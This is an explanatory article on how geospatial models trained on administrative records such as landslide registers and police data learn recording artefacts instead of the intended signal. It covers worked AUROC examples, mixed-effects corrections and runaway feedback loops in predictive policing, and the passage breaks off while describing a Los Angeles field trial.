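# Spurious correlation and shortcut learning in geospatial models trained on administrative labels

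## Administrative labels, intended signals and shortcuts

A geospatial model predicts a property of places, such as how likely a slope is to fail or how poor a village is, from data that cover the whole map. Many of these models learn from administrative labels, which are register entries, official statistics, declarations and legal designations that an authority produced for its own purposes. A model trained this way can score well by predicting how the records came about, such as where officials looked or who filed a report, while learning little about the slopes or villages themselves.

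To build such a model, developers divide the map into places, which may be grid cells, slopes, villages or image tiles, and describe each place by inputs such as satellite images, steepness, rainfall and distance to the nearest road. They give each place a label, for example 1 if a register lists a landslide there and 0 if it does not. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible on some of the places, called the training set. The developers score the model on places they held out, then apply it to the whole map.

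*Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML* (Rolf, 2023) expresses map accuracy as a comparison between the predicted value at each location and a reference value, and states the assumption that someone can measure the reference value. This assumption is weak for administrative labels, because often only the register exists and developers use it both to train the model and to evaluate it.

AUROC is a common measure of how well a model predicts yes-or-no labels. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, define it as an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative case, where a pair counts as 1 if the positive case has the higher score, one half if the two tie, and 0 otherwise. Random guessing gives an expected value of 0.5,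 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

To use the data fully, developers often run a cross-validation, in which they split the places into groups, hold out each group in turn and average the scores. Nearby places tend to have similar values (spatial autocorrelation), so a model can often predict a randomly chosen test place from a training place close to it. Random splits therefore tend to overstate how well a model will do in new areas. Spatial cross-validation holds out whole areas instead of single points. Rolf notes that it can understate performance, because it may force the model to extrapolate further than its real use requires.

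### The terms, and where they come from

A city that wants to map broken road surfaces might train a model on its list of potholes that residents have reported. Each entry on that list is an administrative label. The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Quality Assurance of Administrative Data (QAAD)* (2015) defines administrative data as information that public bodies collect for registration, transactions and record-keeping, with statistics as a secondary use. Here, "administrative label" also covers census and official survey measures, because an authority decided what to count and how in those cases too.

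The intended signal is the state of the world that the user wants predicted, in this case where the asphalt is broken. The labels also depend on the recording process. Someone has to notice the pothole, know whom to call and bother to do so, and a clerk has to enter the complaint. If residents of wealthy streets complain more, the list will show a surplus of potholes there. This surplus is a label artefact, a pattern in the labels that comes from the recording process and not from the intended signal. Expensive parked cars, visible in aerial photographs, will then correlate with listed potholes even if they have nothing to do with broken asphalt, which makes the correlation spurious. A spurious correlation becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it, here by marking a street as broken because of the cars. Finding the correlation in the register's data therefore does not show that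 any model uses it. To measure how far the map is wrong, the city would need reference data, which are measurements of the intended signal gathered independently of the list, such as a laser scan of every street.

The idea of shortcut learning became prominent through work on image recognition. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Nothing in these pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule, and the network learned position instead. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell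 to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape.

A medical case they retell is closer to the administrative setting, because the institution behind the data had left a trace in the inputs. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the image, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

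Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcut rules. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data. Scores therefore stay high until someone uses the model elsewhere. According to Geirhos and colleagues, larger datasets rarely help either.

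Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, formalise the definition. A task maps input features to a target, and some of those features are relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside the relevant set is spurious, however strong it is. Some spurious correlations exist in the world itself, as when water birds appear mostly in front of water. Others enter through data collection, as when only the pictures of water birds carry a photographer's signature. Label artefacts are of this second kind. The correlation between built-up land and wealth, which matters for poverty maps, exists largely in the world itself.

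According to the survey, models learn shortcuts because the training task does not rule them out and because algorithms favour rules that are easy to learn, especially when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. Geospatial inputs make this likely. For example, distance to a road is a single clean number, while the strength of the soil two metres down hardly shows in a satellite image.

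### The recording formula

Let Y be the true event at a place (1 if it happened), L the recorded one and X the inputs. A place can carry a record because an event happened and someone recorded it, or because someone recorded an event that never happened. Adding the two cases gives

P(L=1|X) = P(L=1|Y=1,X) × P(Y=1|X) + P(L=1|Y=0,X) × P(Y=0|X)

If the authority records nothing without an event, the last term is zero, and what remains is

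P(L=1|X) = P(Y=1|X) × P(recorded|Y=1,X)

*Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) uses the same relation. It belongs to the field of learning from positive and unlabelled data, which treats a missing record as unknown instead of as a "no". A model fitted to L estimates the left-hand side, the product. The recording factor may combine several steps. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) gives the example of doctors who test ill and healthy patients but may store only the positive results. The factor then combines the chance of testing a patient with the chance of storing the result.

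A larger register measures the label rate more precisely but does not separate the event rate from the recording rate. A label rate of 8% is consistent with an event rate of 10% with 80% recording, an event rate of 8% with complete recording, or an event rate of 16% with half the events recorded. Rejchel and colleagues call the separation impossible in general. Even if each rate follows a simple logistic curve, the data determine the two curves but not which one describes events and which describes recording. Telling them apart requires a further assumption about the size of the coefficients.

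New York's 311 line receives over three million service requests a year, but a district with few complaints may have few problems or residents who rarely report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) addresses this difficulty. In *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023) get further with street floods by assuming that floods cluster, so a census tract with no reports has probably flooded if all its neighbours report flooding. The inference depends heavily on this assumption, which offers little help where a whole group of adjoining tracts has no reports. For real storms, the researchers also had to test their model on later reports, which had passed through the same reporting process.

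The harm from incomplete records depends on whether an event's chance of being recorded varies with the model's inputs. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) shows that if every event has the same chance of being recorded, a model fitted to the records still ranks places in the right order, and dividing its outputs by that chance gives the true probabilities. If the chance varies with the inputs, neither result holds in general.

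In a hypothetical region, 10,000 places are near roads and 10,000 are far from them. The true event rate is 10% in both groups, so each has 1,000 events. People record 80% of the events near roads and 10% of those far away, so the register holds 800 events near roads and 100 far from them, which gives label rates of 8% and 1%. A model whose only input is whether a place is near a road learns these rates and ranks every near place above every far one.

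Against the register there are 900 positives and 19,100 negatives, of which 9,200 are near roads and 9,900 far from them.

- A random positive is near a road with probability 800/900 = 0.889, and a random negative is far from one with probability 9,900/19,100 = 0.518. The positive therefore outranks the negative in 0.889 × 0.518 = 0.461 of all pairs.
- The two tie when both are near (0.889 × 0.482 = 0.428) or both far (0.111 × 0.518 = 0.058), together 0.486 of all pairs.
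- The AUROC is 0.461 + 0.486/2 ≈ 0.70.

When the model is evaluated against the true events, each half of the region contains half the positives and half the negatives. The positive scores higher than the negative in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the pairs and ties in 0.5. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is no better than chance.

Now add some real signal. Let half the places in each half of the region be steep, with a true event rate of 15% on steep ground and 5% on flat ground, and let recording depend on roads alone, as before. The same arithmetic gives these scores:

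| Inputs of the model | AUROC against the register | AUROC against the true events |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to roads | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Steepness | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.57 |

A developer with only the register would see the score rise from 0.63 to 0.77 after adding road distance to the steepness model, even though the map got worse. The fitted label rates are 12% for steep ground near roads, 4% for flat ground near roads, 1.5% for steep ground far from roads and 0.5% for flat ground far from roads. The model therefore ranks flat ground near roads above steep ground far from them, although events are three times as frequent on the steep ground. Here, road distance is a bias-describing predictor, an input that tracks where labels are missing or distorted. Holding out whole districts would not expose the shortcut if people record events in the same way there. Unlike the shortcut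 in the stars and moons example, a recording shortcut can transfer well to new places and fail only against reference data or labels from a different recording process.

### Noise, distorted labels and proxies

People complain about "bad labels" when labels are randomly noisy, when they are distorted, and when they are correct but a model predicts them through a proxy. These problems have different causes. Random noise is unrelated to the inputs. It occurs when a clerk mistypes a coordinate, or when a fire starts on one of two similar dry hillsides but not the other. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (2025) lists wildfire among the tasks where similar conditions do not always lead to the same outcome. Such noise makes learning harder and lowers scores, but it does not systematically bias the model towards one input over another.

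A label is distorted when it differs from the intended signal in a way that the inputs can predict. The register with gaps far from roads is distorted in this sense. A landslide register such as South Tyrol's, in northern Italy, lists mainly landslides that caused damage, so it is also distorted if it is used to represent all landslides. Sometimes the distortion comes from how the label is defined. *Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (2026) reports that benchmarks for mapping the extent of farm fields often use cropland labels as a proxy. A model can match those labels closely without mapping fields.

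The structure of label errors matters as well as their number. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did not test random pixel flips because earlier work had found that these harm image models less than structured errors do. Instead, they shifted map labels, coarsened them, loosened outlines or dropped objects, and tuned each corruption so that the labels overlapped with the clean ones to the same degree. Shifts in random directions reduced accuracy the least on all nine datasets they compared. They also trained models on five real labels from operational maps or algorithms, for which better labels of the same pixels existed. In four of the five cases, the real label reduced accuracy more than a coarsened one of roughly similar quality. This result is weakened by the imperfect matching, since four of the five real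 labels agreed less with the better label than their simulated counterparts did.

A proxy can mislead even when every label is correct. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined nine models that grade buildings after disasters. Damage clusters, so a model can do well by judging a building by its surroundings. All nine models reached 94 to 96% accuracy on buildings that resembled their neighbours but missed a third to half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones. The researchers then pasted buildings into other neighbourhoods without changing the buildings' pixels. For disasters other than floods, the models called 73 to 87% of intact buildings damaged when they were placed among damaged ones. The pasting itself could have confused the models, but a version that saw only the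 building and a thin rim around it made this mistake in only 4 to 5% of cases. The shortcut is therefore well demonstrated, but it came from real clustering of damage rather than from an administrative recording process, since annotators graded each building on a damage scale.

### When context is legitimate evidence

The damage scale in that study defines flood damage partly by the water around a building, so the surrounding pixels are legitimate evidence for floods, though they are a shortcut for other disasters. When Guo and colleagues removed the surroundings, the overall score (macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1) fell by 0.09 on floods and by 0.01 on other disasters.

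A correlation is thus spurious only relative to a stated target. In Steinmann and colleagues' bird example, if the user wants to classify habitats, the water in the background becomes the relevant feature and the plumage the spurious one. Statisticians usually reserve "spurious" for correlations without a causal link, but machine-learning researchers seldom apply that test. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found four other standards in the literature: whether a correlation is relevant to the task, whether it carries over to new data, whether a person would use it, and whether using it does harm. They add that a non-causal correlation can be useful. For example, the brightness of the night helps to predict the tides because the moon drives both.

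The definition used here is closest to the standard of relevance, but some cases are still hard to classify. Cutting a road into a hillside can destabilise the slope, so distance to a road may carry real information about landslides, even if it also reflects who was there to report them. Either effect could give that input a high weight, and the formula shows why the register alone cannot determine how much each contributes.

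## Landslide registers that record only reported damage

Distance to a road predicts entries in South Tyrol's landslide register so well partly because the register records landslides that lead to an intervention, for example by the road service or the provincial geological office. In this mountainous province of 7,400 km², a slope failure in an empty high valley does no damage and prompts no intervention, so it usually goes unrecorded.

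Steger, Mair and colleagues (2020), in *The necessity to consider the landslide data origin*, modelled 1,928 shallow landslides from this register. Each entry accurately marks the scarp, the upper edge where the ground broke away. The weakness of the register is that some landslides are missing from it.

The researchers first compared places with and without a recorded landslide. Recorded landslides were common on moderately steep ground and rare on flat or very steep ground, which the researchers took to be mostly a real effect. They were also far more common near roads and paths, which the researchers attributed to the recording process. Recorded landslides were rare at high altitude, which could be due to the recording process alone or to both recording and a real effect.

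### Three models of one register

They then built three models, each of which adds up the contributions of its inputs. The contribution of a numerical input such as altitude can be nonlinear.

- The conventional model ignores the recording process and uses inputs such as distance to roads like any others.
- The neutralised model includes the inputs that describe the recording process while it is fitted to the data, but cancels their contributions when it produces the map.
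- The intervention index openly predicts where landslides will require an intervention. It keeps road distance and altitude, and cancels only the differences in record-keeping between municipalities.

The conference presentation of *The necessity to consider the landslide data origin* gives their scores against the register:

| Model | AUROC, random cross-validation | AUROC, spatial cross-validation |
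|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Neutralised | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Intervention index | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Steger, Mair and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Correlation does not imply geomorphic causation in data-driven landslide susceptibility modelling* that none of the three maps shows landslide susceptibility, or how prone each place is to landslides. Omar and Ugaas (2026) quote the 2021 paper's range of 0.59 to 0.61 for the neutralised model in *Occupancy Modelling of Biased Landslide Inventories*.

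The conventional model relied most on distance to streets and paths, altitude, and steepness. Its map gives the highest scores to moderately steep ground low on the hillside and near infrastructure. An equally unstable slope far from any road gets a low score, because its landslides would rarely have been recorded. A planner who trusted the map could therefore choose that slope as a safe building site. Once the new access road was added to the input data, the model would raise the slope's score, even if construction had not changed the slope's stability.

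The model clearly relies on road distance, but nobody has measured how much of the association comes from how landslides are recorded. That would take a complete inventory of South Tyrol's landslides. Some road cuts there probably do cause landslides, but evidence from elsewhere suggests that landslides do not generally cluster near roads. Omar and Ugaas used near-complete inventories of landslides from three earthquakes and found that, in all three, map cells with landslides were farther from public roads than other cells. The median distances were 0.50 against 0.25 km in Iburi (Japan), 0.66 against 0.33 km in Gorkha (Nepal) and 0.81 against 0.62 km in Haiti. Landslides set off by rain may be distributed differently. Omar and Ugaas also cite a comparison of 12 inventories in which only three had an excess of landslides near roads, which was attributed to what the mappers had been asked to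 cover.

Inventories made in other ways have different gaps. Three other inventories of the Gorkha landslides showed almost no road bias, but one of them contained 56% of the landslides on steep slopes and only 28% of those on gentle ones. The association with roads in South Tyrol is therefore expected in a register of interventions, but modellers cannot assume that every landslide dataset has the same artefact.

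The intervention index uses much the same information as the conventional model and has almost identical scores, but its stated target is different. It is meant to predict where the road service will have to intervene, so distance to a road is relevant evidence rather than a shortcut. The researchers tested the index on 64 landslides that caused damage during a storm in November 2019 and reported a prediction rate of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Because these landslides became known through the same kind of damage reporting as the training data, they are a fair test of the index but could not have validated a susceptibility map. Local authorities called the index an "excellent tool" for planning maintenance.

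Even this map needs careful reading, because a recorded landslide can mark a place that is now safer than its surroundings. Steger and colleagues report that slopes engineers had stabilised after earlier landslides did not fail again in recent storms. They therefore recommend showing past interventions together with the index.

The neutralised model's low AUROC is harder to interpret because the landslides used to test it came from the same register. A map that correctly marked remote slopes as unstable would therefore score lower. Omar and Ugaas note that the 2021 paper gives this as a partial explanation. The map also looked poor, with a rather uniform pattern across the hillsides, because little besides steepness remained once the model had cancelled the other influential inputs.

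### Deleting landslides on purpose

South Tyrol has no complete inventory to compare these maps with. An earlier experiment in Austria avoided this problem by starting with a fuller inventory and removing landslides from it. *Incompleteness matters* (Steger, Brenning and colleagues, 2018) summarises the results of the experiment's 34 models.

The researchers used 591 landslides from a 100 km² area in Lower Austria, mapped mainly from detailed laser scans of the terrain. This inventory also had gaps, because farmers level the traces of landslides on their fields while forests preserve them. The team therefore repeated the experiment on an artificial landscape with 2,000 synthetic landslides. Steepness, slope direction, rock type and land cover determined where these landslides occurred, so the true relationships were known.

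In one version of the experiment, they deleted 20% or 80% of the landslides in forests to imitate mapping from aerial photographs, where treetops hide the ground. In another, they deleted the same shares in chosen municipalities, as if several authorities had mapped with unequal care. They then fitted logistic regressions to the depleted inventories, with and without a predictor that described the bias. This predictor was land cover for the forest gaps. For the municipal gaps, they used average annual rainfall because the depleted municipalities happened to be drier than the rest.

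The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event with probability P are P/(1−P), so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the inputs:

log(P/(1−P)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ

If X₁ rises by d while the other inputs stay the same, the odds are multiplied by the odds ratio, exp(β₁d). A ratio of 1 means no association, 2 means that the odds double, and 0.5 means that they halve.

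| Change in the input | Landslides | Odds ratio, full inventory | Odds ratio, 80% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm more annual rain (municipal gaps) | Real | 0.92 | 1.86 |
| 50 mm more annual rain (municipal gaps) | Synthetic | 0.97 | 1.47 |
| 10° steeper, land cover left out (forest gaps) | Real | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| 10° steeper, land cover left out (forest gaps) | Synthetic | 5.4 | 4.0 |

With the full inventory of real landslides, wetter places had slightly lower odds of a landslide. After the deletion, each additional 50 mm of rain appeared to raise the odds by 86%. Annual rainfall in the area ranges from about 900 to 1,100 mm, or four steps of 50 mm, so the model gave the wettest places about twelve times (1.86⁴) the odds of the driest ones under otherwise equal conditions. The same calculation on the full inventory gives a factor of 0.7.

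In the artificial landscape, rainfall played no part in where landslides occurred, so its apparent effect there is entirely an artefact of the labels. An expert checking the model for plausible relationships might well have accepted this effect, because heavy rain does trigger landslides in this part of Austria.

In cross-validation, every model had an AUROC above 0.8 on held-out records, but the highest-scoring models did worst when the researchers compared their predictions with the original landslides. These models combined an inventory missing 80% of the landslides in the affected areas with the predictor that described where landslides were missing. Deleting forest landslides had made the records easier to predict, because a model could now rule out most forested places regardless of their stability.

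Spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole areas for testing, partly revealed the gaps in the records. When 80% of landslides were missing in some municipalities, scores varied more between test areas, and in the artificial landscape they also fell noticeably. When landslides were missing from forests in the artificial landscape, spatial and random cross-validation gave similar results, presumably because the records had the same gaps in the forests of both the training and test areas.

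The effect also depended on the share of landslides missing. Deleting only 20% of the landslides in the affected areas changed the models little, with some local exceptions.

### The dilemma of bias-describing predictors

Leaving out land cover, the predictor that describes the bias, distorts the other coefficients. Forests in the study area tend to grow on steep slopes, so deleting forest landslides also removed many landslides from steep ground. A model without land cover could fit this shortage only by giving less weight to steepness. Its odds ratio for a slope 10° steeper fell from 7.3 to 5.0 with the real landslides, and from 5.4 to 4.0 with the synthetic ones. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for the real landslides (5.5 to 9.8 against 3.7 to 7.0) but not for the synthetic ones (4.8 to 6.1 against 3.5 to 4.5).

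With land cover included, the odds ratio for steepness differed from its original value by 0.9 instead of 2.3 for the real landslides, and by 0.5 instead of 1.4 for the synthetic ones. However, the odds ratio for forest dropped to about 0.1, and the maps showed forests as much safer than they were.

The recording formula, in its version without false records, explains both errors. For rare events the odds are almost equal to the probability, so taking logarithms gives

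log odds of a record ≈ log P(Y=1|X) + log P(recorded|Y=1,X)

Suppose people record every landslide outside forests and 20% of those inside. The last term is then 0 outside forests and log 0.2 ≈ −1.6 inside them. If the model includes land cover, the coefficient for forest absorbs this −1.6 and the coefficient for steepness can stay correct. If the model omits land cover, part of the −1.6 shifts to the coefficients for steepness and any other input correlated with forest.

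### Random intercepts

A model that includes land cover can therefore have a sound coefficient for steepness and a false one for forest. The remedy in the Austrian experiment was to fit the model with the bias-describing variable and predict without it. For this purpose the researchers used a mixed-effects logistic regression:

log(P/(1−P)) = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₖXₖ + γ_g, with γ_g ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here P is the probability of a record and g is the group a place belongs to, such as its land-cover class or municipality. The random intercept γ_g raises or lowers the log odds for the whole group. The coefficients β are the fixed effects, which are the same for all groups. The intercepts have a normal prior distribution centered on zero, so their estimates are closer to zero than they would be if each group were estimated separately, especially for groups with few data.

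To make the map, the researchers set the group intercepts γ_g to zero everywhere, so that the model treats every place as part of an average group. Keeping the estimated intercepts would put the gaps in the inventory back into the map. Setting them to zero removes the recording effect, but also any real effect of the group, such as fewer landslides if tree roots stabilise the soil. It also does not recover the true number of landslides, because records for the average group can be incomplete too.

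This worked well in the experiment. The maps from inventories with 80% deletions resembled those from the full inventories, and the estimates for steepness were about as stable as when land cover was an ordinary predictor. Steger and colleagues report that, of all the models trained on heavily depleted inventories, the mixed-effects models best reproduced the original data, although their lead was small for the municipal gaps. However, the conditions were favourable, because the researchers had deleted landslides at random within known groups and then included those groups in the model.

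The method failed in the Molasse Zone, a small belt of sedimentary rock that covers 3% of the real study area. The whole zone lay inside the depleted municipalities and had only three landslides in the sample. Deleting 80% of the landslides in these municipalities removed all three. Every model trained on this inventory showed the zone as stable, however steep the ground. The random intercept could not correct the error because the zone had no fully recorded municipality to serve as a comparison.

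South Tyrol has the same problem on a larger scale. The neutralised model there also used mixed effects, but many inputs describe the recording process and are correlated with one another. Steger and colleagues point out that altitude affects both how likely a slope is to fail and how likely anyone is to intervene, so cancelling its effect to remove the artefact also discards information about the slopes.

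A later study of the province used information on which areas the inventory effectively covers. Moreno, Steger and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different strategies to incorporate the effectively surveyed area*, tried three approaches:

- include the surveyed area while fitting the model and average out its effect in the map;
- do the same, but also exclude terrain that is trivial to classify, such as valley floors and rock faces;
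- draw the examples of stable and unstable slopes only from the surveyed area.

Researchers found that ignoring the surveyed area can produce a misleading map in some places. Their evidence came from cross-validation and from judging whether the maps were plausible, so it does not show how accurate the corrected maps are on remote slopes.

Omar and Ugaas could measure this kind of accuracy because they simulated reporting from near-complete inventories of landslides triggered by earthquakes. Their simulated observers, which included a news catalogue and a public agency, recorded between 18% and 41% of the map cells with landslides. Both the conventional and the neutralised models used roads and built-up land as inputs during fitting, but the neutralised models then set these inputs to their average for the map. This uses the same logic as the random intercept but treats the inputs as fixed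 effects. The table gives average AUROCs against the near-complete inventories, with a range where results differed between types of neutralised model.

| Earthquake | Conventional | Neutralised | Trained on the near-complete inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorkha, 2015 | 0.69 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.86 |
| Haiti, 2010 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Iburi, 2018 | 0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.82 |

The conventional models greatly underestimated landslide rates in remote terrain. In Gorkha and Iburi, the ratio of the predicted rate in the most remote quarter of the area to that in the quarter nearest to roads was typically only 6 to 17% of the correct value. Neutralising the inputs recovered most of the lost accuracy in Gorkha and more than half in Haiti.

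Neutralising the road inputs lowered the average score in Iburi, although the results varied a good deal between the five simulated runs. Steepness and road distance were more closely correlated in Iburi than at the other two sites. Omar and Ugaas suggest that a flexible model may have learned part of the terrain's real effect through the road inputs and lost it when those inputs were neutralised. They do not consider this explanation established, but it resembles the difficulty in South Tyrol.

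### National maps of Austria and China

National inventories often combine the work of several authorities, so their completeness varies by region. Lima, Steger and Glade (2021), in *Counteracting flawed landslide data in statistically based landslide susceptibility modelling*, merged nine inventories with 23,891 landslides to map the whole of Austria. The largest inventory, which covers 73% of the country and consists mostly of digitised historical records, has 0.13 landslides per km². The inventory for Lower Austria, mapped systematically from laser scans, has 0.68. Part of this difference is real, because Lower Austria contains rock especially prone to landslides.

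One study compared an ordinary logistic regression with a mixed-effects model that had random intercepts for land cover and for the nine mapping areas. On a grid of 100 m cells, the ordinary model scored slightly higher in both random cross-validation (0.842 against 0.834) and spatial cross-validation (0.778 against 0.773). The maps differed much more than these scores. In a steep part of the Tyrolean Alps with few recorded landslides, the ordinary model's predicted values were below 0.5 in 94% of the cells, compared with 53% for the mixed-effects model.

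Lima and colleagues consider the second map more plausible because the area is known for its landslides and for its poor records. The case for the corrected map depends on geological knowledge of the area, since the higher scores alone are weak evidence. Setting the intercept of a sparsely recorded area to zero raises its scores whether landslides there are poorly mapped or rare.

*National-scale data-driven rainfall induced landslide susceptibility mapping for China*, by Lin, Lima and colleagues, found a similar pattern in random cross-validation. A model that ignored the gaps in the records had the highest median AUROC, 0.90, but its map largely reflected where records existed. Leaving out the inputs related to the gaps made the map less biased, but it still showed low susceptibility in poorly recorded areas such as the Kunlun Mountains, on the northern edge of the Tibetan Plateau. The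 researchers judged the map most plausible when they treated these inputs as random effects.

The random-effects model also performed best in China under spatial cross-validation, with a median AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the model that did not account for the gaps and 0.79 for the one that omitted the inputs. A likely reason is that record-keeping varies between Chinese regions, so a model that has learned the gaps in some regions does worse in others. In South Tyrol, where damage is the basis for recording landslides throughout the province, holding out whole areas lowered the conventional model's AUROC by only 0.01.

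## Police records and flood claims

A landslide in South Tyrol enters the register after it causes damage that someone has to deal with. A crime enters police records when a victim reports it or an officer comes across it, so these records depend on how willing residents are to call the police and on where officers patrol. Many police departments use the records to predict where crime will happen and send patrols there. The predictions can influence which crimes officers find, and so which labels the model learns from next.

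### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. To estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid, they combined a 2011 national survey on drug use with a synthetic population, which is a simulated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city.

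The estimated rate of drug use was fairly uniform, so the number of users mostly followed population density. In the 2010 police records, however, West Oakland and the area around International Boulevard, both largely non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

The researchers then fed the records to an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of predictive policing software, had published. For each grid square r, it estimates the crime rate at time t as

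λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − t_i))

Here μ_r is the square's constant background rate, and the sum covers all earlier recorded crimes in the square, at times t_i. Each record initially raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω, as the risk of aftershocks fades after an earthquake. The algorithm uses only the places and times of past records, so it cannot distinguish a square with a lot of crime from one with a lot of patrols.

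For each day of 2011, Lum and Isaac recorded which squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was roughly equal across the groups.

The estimate places drug use where users live, although police may find it elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the records concerned possession rather than dealing, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social venues. Real differences between neighbourhoods, for example in street dealing, could explain part of the gap but are unlikely to explain a factor of 200.

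PredPol objected that its product did not use data on drug offences or arrests. Lum answered that the Oakland data also included incidents without an arrest, and that any police data will reflect uneven recording. Still, the experiment only shows how a published algorithm behaves when given drug records, and no officer patrolled according to these predictions.

### How patrols produce the next labels

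Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and those crimes were added to the training data. The predicted crime rate in flagged squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The 20% was an assumption, but the mechanism does not depend on the exact figure.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model the mechanism as an urn of balls in two colours, with one colour for each of two districts. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The first version of the model leaves out crimes that residents report and assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

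If both districts have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this. The long-run share of visits to district A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. With many balls at the start, the share stays close to its starting value, so an old imbalance in the records persists.

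If the rates differ, the share of visits to the district with more crime approaches 100%, even if the rates are 11% and 10%.

A larger gap makes the process easier to follow. Suppose the police send out 100 patrols each round and divide them between two districts, North and South, in proportion to all records so far. Patrols find 30 crimes per 100 visits in North and 20 in South, so an allocation in proportion to crime would send 60% of them to North. Both districts start with 10 records, so each gets 50 patrols in the first round. These patrols find 15 crimes in North and 10 in South. North now has 25 records and South has 20, so North gets 56% of the next patrols. The table continues this calculation, using the average number of crimes found.

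| After round | Records in North | Records in South | Next patrols to North | Next patrols to North, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 56% | 54% |
| 2 | 42 | 29 | 59% | 56% |
| 3 | 59 | 37 | 62% | 57% |
| 5 | 97 | 52 | 65% | 58% |
| 10 | 198 | 85 | 70% | 59% |
| 100 | about 2,360 | about 440 | 84% | 60% |

The share passes the correct 60% in the third round and keeps rising, because North's higher crime rate brings it more patrols and also means that each patrol finds more crimes. If 60 patrols in North find 18 crimes and 40 patrols in South find 8, 69% of the new records come from North.

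The last column shows the results of the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose. The police keep each find for training with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. When North has 60% of the patrols, they keep on average 40% of its 18 finds and 60% of South's 8, which leaves 7.2 and 4.8, a ratio of 60 to 40. Weighting each find by the inverse of the patrol rate would have the same effect, and survey statisticians do this when some people are more likely to enter a sample than others. Both methods change only the input data, so the prediction software can stay the same.

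Reports from residents limit the loop, since they arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Let λ_A and λ_B be the two crime rates, w the weight of crimes that officers find and 1 − w the weight of crimes that residents report. If residents also report at the true rate, the share x of patrols in district A settles where it equals A's share of new records:

x = [wλ_A x + (1−w)λ_A] / [wλ_A x + wλ_B(1−x) + (1−w)(λ_A + λ_B)]

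With w = 1, the share for the district with more crime rises to 100%. With w = 0, it settles at the correct value. With equal weights, North's share settles at 65% instead of 60%. For the two Oakland districts with the most records, Ensign and colleagues estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, so the correct share for the first is 56.7%, while the equation with equal weights gives about 60%. The share therefore rises to 100% only if the training data come entirely from patrols. With mixed data, it stays too high, but by a limited amount.

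The researchers also simulated a year of policing with the PredPol algorithm itself, 300 times for each pair of districts. Without the correction, the allocation varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct share. With it, the allocation stayed around the correct share but was still noisy.

The correction removes only the effect of how many patrols a district gets. If officers in North record minor offences that they would ignore in South, the corrected share will still follow what they record. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail when discovered and reported crimes do not track true crime rates.

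### Field evidence on arrests

Vendors replied that real systems mostly learn from property and violent crimes that victims report, so extra patrols do not automatically create extra labels. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined arrests during a randomised trial of such a system in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty 500-by-500-foot boxes to patrol. The map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, assigned at random, and the officers did not know which.

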